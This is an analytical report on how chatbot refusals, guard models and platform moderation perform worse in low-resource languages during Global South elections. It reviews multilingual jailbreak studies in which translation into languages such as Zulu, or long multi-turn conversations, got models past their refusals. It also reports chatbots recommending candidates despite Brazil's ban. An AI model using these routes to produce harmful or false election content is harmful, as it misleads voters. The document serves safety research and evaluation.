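# Uneven AI and Platform Safeguards Across Languages in Global South Elections

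## The languages, the safeguards and the elections in question

AI companies and social media platforms use safeguards to try to stop harmful and false material from spreading. Chatbots decline some requests, automated filters screen text, moderators take down posts, and platforms check advertisements before they run. Some governments add legal duties, which are also safeguards. Companies have built most of these safeguards around English, and they often work less well in languages such as Yoruba, Hausa, Tamil or Ga. The language gap is the difference in a safeguard's measured performance between English and another language on the same task.

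The gap matters at election time because a false claim about when or where to vote does its damage within days. Many of the elections researchers have studied took place in the Global South, a loose label for the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. The label is a poor guide to how much data a language has for AI. Spanish, the main language of most of Latin America, is among the seven languages with the most data, while Irish is in the same low-data class as Zulu.

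### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. Labelled data are texts that people have marked with the answer a system should learn, such as "hate speech" or "harmless". In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled data and unlabelled text each had. They counted labelled datasets in two large research catalogues and used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

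| Class | Supply of data | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
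| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, French | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Speaker numbers are a poor predictor of these classes. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Belarusian, with 5.1 million, in the higher class 3.

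Another measure is a language's share of the web pages that the organisation Common Crawl copies and publishes, which are a common source of training text. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%. Kiswahili's share is 0.0095%, isiZulu's is 0.0011% and isiXhosa's is 0.0007%. English made up 40.6% of the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). That is roughly 4,300 English pages for every page in Kiswahili and 37,000 for every page in isiZulu, though the figures come from different crawls. Common Crawl assigns each page to its main detected language, so the percentages count pages regardless of length.

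The two measures do not always match. Afrikaans and Swahili (Kiswahili) have the same share of pages, but Joshi and colleagues put Afrikaans in class 3 and Swahili in class 2. Hindi, with about 0.2% of Common Crawl, is above the 0.1% threshold, while Malayalam, with 0.017% of one crawl, is well below it, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages. Persian is well above the threshold at 0.70%, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that it is short of labelled data, which developers need to build a filter. Even clearly low-resource languages differ widely in how much text they have. Hausa has about 40 times as much as Fongbe, a language of Benin, according to *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026).

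A single language name can also cover very different kinds of text. *Bots on Ballots*, Democracy Reporting International's audit of chatbots before Ghana's 2024 election, notes that Akan, the language of 47.5% of Ghanaians, includes the dialects Twi and Fante. A good result in one dialect may not hold in the other. Messages can also combine two or more languages, which is called code-mixing. Nigerians discussing politics often switch between English, Pidgin and a local language, and *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) cites research in which hate-speech filters did far worse on such messages than their reported scores implied.

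Script also matters. Tajik and Persian speakers largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Persian uses Arabic ones, so training a system on Persian text doesn't prepare it for Tajik characters. Many Tamil speakers type Tamil in Latin letters. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) documents the training data for one Tamil model, which include a romanised chat set of 33 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) out of 39.4 billion.

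### One false claim and the safeguards in its way

In a hypothetical case set in late November 2024, someone wants a rival candidate's supporters in Ghana to stay at home on election day, 7 December. They plan to tell these voters, in Twi, that the Electoral Commission has moved polling to 9 December.

If the author asks a chatbot to write the announcement, the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. But the model has access only to the conversation. It cannot check who is asking or where the text will go, and a request for a short notice about a new polling date looks innocent in any language. The company that runs the model also has account records and can compare many conversations. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that were producing English-language comments and articles about this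 election in favour of Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia. The company linked the accounts to a commercial entity with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.

Many developers add a guard model, a separate AI model that checks prompts or answers against a safety policy. WildGuard, an open-source example, classifies whether a prompt is harmful and whether the answer refuses or complies. A guard model like this works from the text of the exchange and usually has no information about the account behind it. If someone writes the Twi message by hand, without the chatbot, the guard model doesn't check it.

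Once the claim is on a platform such as Facebook, a classifier, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, can examine it. The platform has the post, the account's history and any user reports, but generally has no record of how the author produced the text. Human moderators handle some of the posts that the classifier or users flag. A moderator who reads Twi and follows Ghanaian politics can recognise a false polling date that the classifier missed.

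The author may also pay to promote the post. Platforms review advertisements before publishing them and have the advertiser's account and chosen audience on record, so this review could stop the claim before any voter reads it.

A reader then copies the message into a family group on WhatsApp. The app encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in the conversation can decode them and a classifier on the company's servers cannot scan the text. The company still knows which accounts exchange messages and when, but to see the content, it depends on members to report a message. Fact-checkers depend on members to forward doubtful messages to a tipline, a messaging account that collects them for checking. Legal experts cited by The Rio Times warned that Brazil's 2026 election rules leave the status of private messaging apps unclear.

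Finally, a doubtful voter in the group asks a chatbot, in Twi, when the election is. The chatbot can draw on the question, its training and sometimes a web search, but it has no access to the rumour unless the voter types it in. Democracy Reporting International put this question to four chatbots in November 2024, along with one about voting hours. It treated giving no answer as better than giving a wrong one, reasoning that a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. That is plausible, although a voter who has just read a confident message from a cousin may not look any further.

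### Two kinds of error, and how to measure them

Safeguards can fail by flagging harmless speech (over-flagging) or by missing harmful speech (under-protection). Both have happened recently in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *The impact of digital platforms on Myanmar’s media during the 2025–6 elections* (2026) surveyed 44 independent news outlets around the military's elections of December 2025 and January 2026. Platforms had deleted journalism from all 44, and 76% had lost photographs. The deleted images included citizenship cards that one outlet had used in reporting on the removal of ethnic minorities from voting lists. The project that ran the survey was also helping these outlets deal with digital attacks, so they were probably worse affected than the average newsroom.

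Over roughly the same period, Human Rights Myanmar tracked 232 Facebook posts that it judged to be hate speech serious enough to restrict under international law. It watched each post for a month, and in that time either Facebook or the users who posted them removed more than half. The group then reported the rest, and appealed where Facebook rejected the report and allowed an appeal. Over a third of the 232 posts were still online after the reports and appeals.

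Neither investigation measured a language gap, because neither included a comparison in English. Facebook might have deleted the same photographs from an English-language outlet. A test in Kenya before its 2022 election does not clearly show a gap either. The campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove found that Facebook approved advertisements containing explicit hate speech in both English and Swahili, so the check appears to have failed in both languages. Olofsson reads the episode as part of a pattern in which safeguards fail most severely in languages that AI supports poorly.

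To show a gap between two languages, researchers have to set the same task in both. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to put harmful English prompts into four African languages, then translated the results back and compared them with the originals. They kept only prompts that scored well on three measures of similarity, which left 47 single questions and 55 longer conversations. Without such a check, a model may produce a harmless answer because the translated question made no sense. Even a good translation carries over the idioms and concerns of the original English, so *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) recommends building both translated and localised test sets. Native speakers rewrite localised prompts with local idioms and references, which makes them closer to what people type, but the task is then no longer quite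 the same as the English one.

Researchers usually score filters by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose that 1,000 Hausa posts contain 60 violations. A lenient filter raises 45 alarms, of which 36 are correct, so it catches 60% of the violations and 80% of its alarms are correct. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of alarms and violations, here 72 divided by 105, or 69 on the 100-point scale. A strict filter that raises 80 alarms on the same posts, 48 of them correct, also has an F1 of 69. But the lenient filter misses 24 violations and flags 9 harmless posts, while the strict filter misses 12 violations and flags 32 harmless posts. F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether a filter's errors in a language are mostly missed violations or wrongly flagged posts.

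The usual score for models is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. Ivanova calculates it as 1 minus the refusal rate. If a model refuses 46 of 50 harmful requests in English and carries out the other 4, its compliance rate is 8%. If it refuses 30 of the same requests in Hausa, carries out 12 and answers 8 with gibberish, Ivanova's method gives a rate of 40%. Counting only the requests it carried out gives 24%, which reduces the gap with English from 32 percentage points to 16. Marx and Dunaiski avoid the problem by putting nonsensical and unrelated answers in a separate category. Weak models in low-resource languages produce many such answers, so the choice of method can change a result considerably.

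### Where the election evidence comes from

The election evidence comes from separate projects in a handful of countries. The projects in Ghana and Senegal put voters' questions to chatbots. For Ghana's December 2024 election, Democracy Reporting International asked 11 questions in English and four local languages: Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga. About 85% of the population speaks one of these four.

The Senegal audit covered the legislative elections of 17 November 2024. The pan-African civic group AfricTivistes worked on it with Democracy Reporting International and put 14 questions to five chatbots in French and Wolof, with French as the baseline. The test date is unclear, because AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025) gives April 2025, while its *AI in elections and the challenge to information integrity* gives October 2024. The difference matters because by April the chatbots could have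 drawn on five months of coverage of a finished election.

The evidence from Myanmar concerns moderation, while Brazil, which voted on 4 October 2026, is chiefly a test of legal duties. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates, even when a user asks. Weeks later, the news agency AFP found that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini were still doing so, according to Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box*. *Boca de IA* (2026), from the Rio de Janeiro institute ITS Rio, reports tests run in March and May, before and after the rule took effect. Portuguese is a well-resourced language, and these tests compare chatbots and dates but cover no other language.

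Coverage is patchy. None of these projects followed a claim through the whole chain. The chatbot audits tested models that their developers have since replaced. In Ghana, the testers asked each question once, so each chatbot gave only 11 answers in each language, and one different answer would change an accuracy figure by about nine percentage points.

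## How often AI models refuse harmful requests in different languages

Researchers usually compare refusal across languages by sending a model the same harmful requests in English and in translation, then sorting the answers into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense. In 2023, these tests found a very large gap in refusals between English and some other languages. The gap for single requests has probably narrowed since then, but it is hard to say by how much because later studies used different models, requests and languages.

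### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and sorted them by hand. GPT-4 carried out just under 1% of the instructions in English and 79% in low-resource languages.

That 79% combines four languages. Yong and colleagues counted an instruction as a success if GPT-4 carried it out in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, so the figure describes an attacker who is willing to try all four. Someone writing in only one of them would have had a success rate of between 16% and 53%, and the average of the four is 35%. This is how GPT-4 answered in eight of the languages:

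| Language | Carried out | Refused | Unclear or nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

Some of the harmful answers were also less useful than English ones would have been. Yong and colleagues found that the answers GPT-4 gave in English to a well-known jailbreak were more detailed and used more sophisticated vocabulary. Compliance rates don't reflect this difference because they count every harmful answer equally.

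In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages and a separate group of speakers check a sample. The researchers tested the same version of GPT-4, along with GPT-3.5, which the free version of ChatGPT then used. GPT-4 also judged the answers after they were translated back into English, and in a pilot its judgments had closely matched those of human judges.

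ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts in English. The average rate across three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) was 4.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4. Across three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), it was 14.9% and 10.2%. The common claim that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to receive harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages comes from these figures.

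Bengali, with a rate of 28%, accounts for much of the threefold difference for ChatGPT. The rate in Swahili was 7.9%, the same as in Vietnamese and less than half the rate in Thai, a language with more data. GPT-4's rates correspond more closely to how much data each language has, and were higher in all three low-resource languages than in any of the other six.

The two studies agree closely on Bengali, where harmful prompts succeeded against GPT-4 12.7% of the time in one and 13.3% in the other, despite different prompts and translation methods. Their results for low-resource languages as a group differ widely. When Deng and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if it worked in any of their three low-resource languages, the rate was 23%, compared with 79% across the other study's four. The extra language explains little of that gap. GPT-4 was much more vulnerable in Zulu and Scots Gaelic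 than in Swahili or Javanese, although all of these count as low-resource.

Deng and colleagues also combined the prompts with jailbreak text of a kind that circulated online. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose to 28% in English and to an average of 41% in the other nine languages. The jailbreak text widened the gap from 5 to 12 percentage points, but the average rate in the other languages fell from about six times the English rate to 1.4 times.

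### Single requests to later models

In a May 2026 study, Marx and Dunaiski found that translating a harmful request into an African language now rarely works by itself. They tested seven commercial models, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 47 prompts from the set built by Deng and colleagues. They used English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight prompts) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). All seven models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

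Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be chance (p = 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The test could still have missed a real gap, because it used only 47 prompts per language. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 2% in English and 8% in isiZulu, the test would produce about one harmful answer in English and four in isiZulu, a difference too small to detect reliably.

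Marx and Dunaiski take their low rates of harmful answers as a sign of better safeguards, and contrast them with the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili in 2023. But the 83% came from prompts with added jailbreak text. For plain prompts translated into Swahili, the 2023 rates were 7.9% for ChatGPT and 6.3% for GPT-4, so translation alone rarely produced harmful answers then either.

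The evidence of improvement is better for Zulu. GPT-4 carried out 53% of harmful instructions in Zulu in 2023, and the worst of the seven later models carried out 17%. These figures come from different sets of prompts, but GPT-4 complied at nearly the same rate on both sets in English and in Bengali, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain much of the fall. Filtering may explain some of it, since Marx and Dunaiski discarded most of their prompts over translation quality, while Yong and colleagues kept all of theirs.

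### Long conversations

The safeguards failed much more often in conversations of several messages. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards something harmful, and replayed them first in English and then in machine translation. Averaged over the seven models, 73% of the conversations ended in harmful content in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Kiswahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. English had the highest average rate, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model, produced harmful content more often in Afrikaans (60%) than in English (53%).

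The test's conversations came from a collection of 537 attempts that had already succeeded in English against some model. A translated script also can't adapt when the model misreads a message and the conversation drifts. The English success rates are therefore probably too high to represent ordinary attempts at misuse, and the gap between English and isiXhosa is partly due to the test's design. The test still shows that a person who wanted to misuse these models didn't need a low-resource language.

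In reported tests with MM-ART, an automated testing method, AI models had up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English prompts. This comparison changes both the language and the length of the exchange. Safeguards also fail more often in long English conversations, so much of the increase may be due to length rather than language.

### A small test of Llama 3.1

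Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, cites the MM-ART figure and adds a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model Meta released in 2024 that anyone can download. Gaikwad drew 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and used an open translation model to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small guard model then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

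The model gave no unsafe answers to the requests in English. In the other five languages, it answered the same requests unsafely in 35 of 375 attempts (9.3%), with five to eight unsafe answers in each language. Most were to the 25 "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background text. Outside English, the model gave unsafe answers to 19% of these, compared with 4% of the 50 plain requests. The rate was highest for contextual requests in Swahili and Yoruba, at 6 of 25 (24%) in each language.

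Counts this small are compatible with a wide range of true rates. Gaikwad reports a 95% confidence interval, which gives that range, for each language and type of request. The intervals in the first two rows below come from applying the same formula to the totals.

| Requests | Unsafe answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, English | 0 of 75 | 0% to 4.9% |
| All, five other languages together | 35 of 375 | 6.8% to 12.7% |
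| Contextual, English | 0 of 25 | 0% to 13.3% |
| Contextual, Yoruba | 6 of 25 | 11.5% to 43.4% |

The intervals for the totals do not overlap. Even if the true rate were 4.9% for English, the top of its range, and 6.8% for the other languages, the bottom of theirs, English would still be lower. Gaikwad's own test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.0013. For contextual requests, the English and Yoruba intervals do overlap, so a true rate of 12% or 13% in both languages would fit the counts.

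The 375 attempts behind the pooled figure are not independent, because the same 75 requests appear in all five languages, and one that draws an unsafe answer in Hindi may well draw one in Bengali. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests drew unsafe answers in Swahili, and none of the eight did so in English. If language made no difference, each would have been as likely to draw its unsafe answer in English as in Swahili, and the chance of all eight doing so in Swahili would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, which had only five unsafe answers, the chance is 1 in 32. The finding that this model is less safe outside English therefore still holds.

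The same calculation for the six contextual requests in Yoruba gives 1 in 64. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because the experiment has ten combinations of language and request type, and this is one of the two highest. The result also depends on six labels from a guard model that no Yoruba speaker has checked. If two of the six were wrong, the rate would drop from 24% to 16%, with an interval from 6% to 35%. The 24% figure is therefore too uncertain to quote as the model's failure rate in Yoruba.

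Gaikwad considers the figures a lower bound because machine translation loses the slang and local references that real users would include. That may be right, but errors by the guard model could push the figures in either direction. A rough check on the translations kept only requests where two translation systems broadly agreed. This changed the rate in each language by at most 2.4 percentage points, but there was no equivalent check on the labels.

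Gaikwad also contrasts the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the difference. The comparison is weak, because the 79% comes from a different model and counts a request as a success if it worked in any of four languages. A closer comparison is Bengali, where the rate was about 13% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 10.7% for Llama 3.1, on different requests. These figures are too close to show a clear improvement.

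### When nonsense passes for safety

A model that misunderstands a badly translated request can look safe because its irrelevant reply contains nothing harmful. Yong and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes translated the request into English and named its language, but didn't answer it. In other cases, it repeated phrases or took "script" to mean a play when the request was for a computer program.

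The Hmong results depend heavily on how unclear answers are counted. GPT-4 carried out 29% of the Hmong instructions, refused 5% and gave unclear answers to the rest. Ivanova's method, which counts everything except refusals, raises the figure to 95%. Leaving out the unclear answers gives 86%. GPT-4 was much safer in Hmong than in Zulu by the first measure, but more dangerous by the other two. The low refusal rate suggests that when GPT-4 did not carry out a harmful instruction in Hmong, it was mostly because it did not understand it.

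Models with little or no safety training can appear safer in a language they handle badly. Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model without specific safety tuning. It gave unsafe answers to 57% of the prompts in English and only 23% in Bengali, but 75% of its Bengali answers were invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Llama 2, which did have safety training, gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of the Bengali prompts and invalid answers to 41%. These figures don't show how often Llama 2 would have refused a Bengali prompt that it understood.

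A model's poor command of a language can also make that language look safer than English. Gaikwad began with 100 requests and dropped 25 that asked for copyrighted text. Llama 3.1 reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so English looked less safe only because the model was better at it.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that poor translation, not stronger safeguards, explains why long conversations succeeded less often in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Both languages produced more gibberish and unrelated answers. Across languages, success also rose with translation quality, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the quality measure. Correlations that high probably rest on averages for a handful of languages. The models also write well in the languages that Google translates well.

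Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. The share of conversations ending in harmful content rose from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu. They take this as confirmation that bad translation had held the rates down. But the rate in English, where there was no translation to correct, rose even more, from 73% to 88%. The speakers could also react to the model's answers, unlike a fixed script, and they worked with three of the seven models. Rates also varied widely between testers, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu. Better wording probably helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the testers' conversational skill.

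Translation quality seems to matter less in better-supported languages. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers across the nine languages changed only from 10.2% to 11.2%. The problem is most serious in languages where both the translation system and the model are weak, and a low rate of unsafe answers is least reassuring there. If a developer improves a model's isiXhosa without also training it to refuse harmful requests in isiXhosa, the model could start giving competent harmful answers where it used to produce harmless nonsense. Developers cannot assume that a model that becomes fluent in a new language will also refuse harmful requests in it, for reasons connected with the refusal direction, the internal difference between how a model represents harmful and harmless requests.

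In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the safety gap persists. The review relies partly on the 2023 results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so it supports the general pattern but is a poor guide to the size of the gap today. They also note that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages of other multilingual regions. One of the few African cases concerns OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people. A user could receive that answer without trying to misuse the model.

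### What the AI companies report

The companies that build the leading models test them before release and publish some of the results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) has the most detail on languages. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested it with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company or developer adds to every conversation) and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service.

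Anthropic gives only one figure for all seven languages, which could hide a large gap between them. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in every language, or about 4% in six and 13% in the seventh. None of the seven is an African low-resource language, and none falls below the 0.1% threshold, so the result does not directly measure failure rates in Hausa or Twi.

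The card shows that a newer model does not necessarily refuse harmful requests more reliably than an older one. Without a system prompt, the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, gave harmless answers 97.09% of the time. Anthropic attributes most of the new model's shortfall against another recent model, Claude Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs, which it graded strictly. The same test also measured refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The new model refused none of these without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. These figures also combine all seven languages, so they can't show whether Hindi speakers get more unnecessary refusals than English speakers.

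OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes large improvements in resistance to jailbreaks, but it does not break down its results on harmful requests and jailbreaks by language. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. Many of OpenAI's other tests draw on difficult conversations from real use, which may well include languages other than English, but the card does not give the proportion.

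Google reports multilingual safety as a change from one model to the next. The change is about 0.1% in both Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. Without the starting level, readers can't tell whether the models refuse nearly all harmful requests or often fail to. Each figure also combines an unspecified set of languages. These are not the company's latest results, since its *Model cards* page lists a newer document, for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

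Anthropic also tests requests about elections, using 300 prompts that break its rules and 300 harmless ones, all based on patterns in real use. Without a system prompt, the September model gave harmless answers to 99.67% of the harmful prompts (one failure in 300) and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations about elections, it behaved appropriately throughout in 90% of cases, give or take 5 percentage points. Anthropic does not state the language of either test. The card also describes a simulated voter-suppression campaign, but that exercise tested the capabilities of a version of the model without safeguards, so it gives no refusal rate.

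Neither the academic studies nor the multilingual tests in these cards give a refusal rate for election requests in a low-resource language. The closest evidence is from 2023, when Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in low-resource languages and found that misinformation was one of the three topics that most often produced harmful answers. Their misinformation requests, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and misleading reviews, were openly harmful, like most requests in these tests. Even a high refusal rate on such tests would therefore be weak evidence that a model would refuse to write a text that looks as innocent as the false polling notice in Twi.

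## Why refusal weakens inside the model

Compliance rates show how often a model carries out harmful requests in a language such as Tajik, but not whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose weights anyone can download, by comparing a model's internal states as it processes the same request in different languages.

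### How English safety training reaches other languages

A model splits a request into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state at that point. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each state. The same weights handle every language, and translations of one sentence often produce similar states in the middle layers.

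Safety training adjusts the model's weights so that the internal states typical of harmful requests lead to a refusal. Most of the training examples are in English. If a Swahili request produces a state close to that of its English counterpart, a refusal should follow even if the training included no Swahili. This can fail if the tokenizer splits the request into fragments so small that the model loses its meaning. It can also fail when the model processes the meaning well enough, because its state may carry little sign of harm, or a sign too weak to trigger a refusal.

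In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) measured how well refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, that other developers had altered to weaken their refusals. They trained each model on 2,889 English examples, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request, and tested it in 12 European languages. The requests covered 14 categories of harm, including elections.

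Averaged over the 12 languages, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests before this English-only training and 2.5% after it. The larger model went from 68% to 5.1%. Training on English examples alone therefore eliminated most of the harmful answers, even in the other 11 languages. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages lowered the Slovak rate to 0.7% and the Slovenian rate to 1.5%.

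Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough, which is fair for the larger model. The smaller model, however, gave slightly fewer harmful answers after training in English alone than after training in all 12 languages (2.5% against 3.5%), although it also replied in a different language from the question much more often. It gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests after English-only training, compared with 8.1% after Latvian-only training. After Latvian-only training, it also gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests.

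The experiment may overstate the effect of English training. The altered models had already been through Meta's safety training, and the English examples may have partly revived what was left of it. All 12 languages also have far more text available than Hausa or Twi. The paper's "low-resource" group includes Polish, which Joshi and colleagues place in the second-highest of their six resource classes.

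### The refusal direction

To compare languages inside a model, researchers need a way to measure the sign of harm. The usual one is the refusal direction, the average internal state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = mean state (harmful prompts) − mean state (harmless prompts)

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each language. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, just before it begins its answer. Averaging these states cancels most of the differences between requests, such as their subject, and leaves what the harmful prompts have in common.

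Suppose a state had two numbers instead of 3,584. If harmful English prompts averaged (6, 3) and harmless ones (2, 3), the direction would be the difference, (4, 0). A prompt's harmfulness score is its position along the direction, which in this example is its first number. A prompt with the state (5, 8) would therefore score 5, close to the harmful average of 6.

Researchers can also push a state along the direction and see what the model does:

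new state = old state + α × refusal direction

With α at 0.5, the state (3, 8) becomes (5, 8). If the model then refuses a request it would otherwise have carried out, the direction helps cause refusals and is not just a by-product of them.

Describing refusal as a single direction in the model is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, such as safety refusals and replies to incomplete requests, and found that they had distinct directions. But shifting the model's activations along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so one direction is a reasonable summary if the only question is whether a model refuses.

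### A shared direction and a weaker separation

Wang and colleagues translated one set of English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate and found that the languages' refusal directions were roughly parallel. When they pushed the internal states of three small open models along the refusal direction found in English, German or Thai, compliance fell to zero or nearly zero in most languages. They call the direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably.

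Yoruba was the exception. Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with about 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction reduced this only to 28%. Ivanova points out that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so the experiment could not show whether the problem was specific to Yoruba. Ivanova's study repeats the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B and adds Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia.

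Both studies also used the silhouette score to measure how well each model's states separated harmful from harmless prompts. The score compares a prompt's average distance from the other group with its average distance from its own. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. A prompt that scores 0.356 is about 55% further from the other group than from its own, and one that scores 0.065 is about 7% further.

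| Model and study | Language | Compliance rate | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues) | English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| | German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| | Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
| | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Ivanova) | English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

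Ivanova concludes that the sharing is a matter of degree, and the Qwen figures fit that well. Compliance rises as Joshi and colleagues' resource class falls, from English (class 5) through Belarusian (3) and Yoruba (2) to Bashkir and Tajik (1), while separation shrinks almost in step. These figures cover only five languages in one model. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three added languages and relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations.

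The Llama figures fit less well. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation for failures outside English, but Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German and still complied about 24 times as often in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher separation score in Yoruba than in German. The researchers attribute this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group, which raises the score even when the harmless prompts are close by. If so, a separation score cannot by itself predict how often a model will refuse.

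Adding the English direction is a better test because it changes the model's behaviour. In Ivanova's experiment, it cut compliance from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Compliance fell by about half in Bashkir and Tajik, much as it did for Yoruba in Gemma. So Qwen can refuse in Tajik if its internal state is shifted far enough, which an ordinary Tajik prompt usually doesn't do. But even with the direction added, Qwen still complied with more than two-fifths of the Tajik requests. The figures also don't show how many harmless requests the model would refuse with the direction added.

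Ivanova's compliance rates probably overstate the danger because they include nonsensical answers. For Belarusian, the study's attack success rate is 16%, well below the 24.7% compliance rate.

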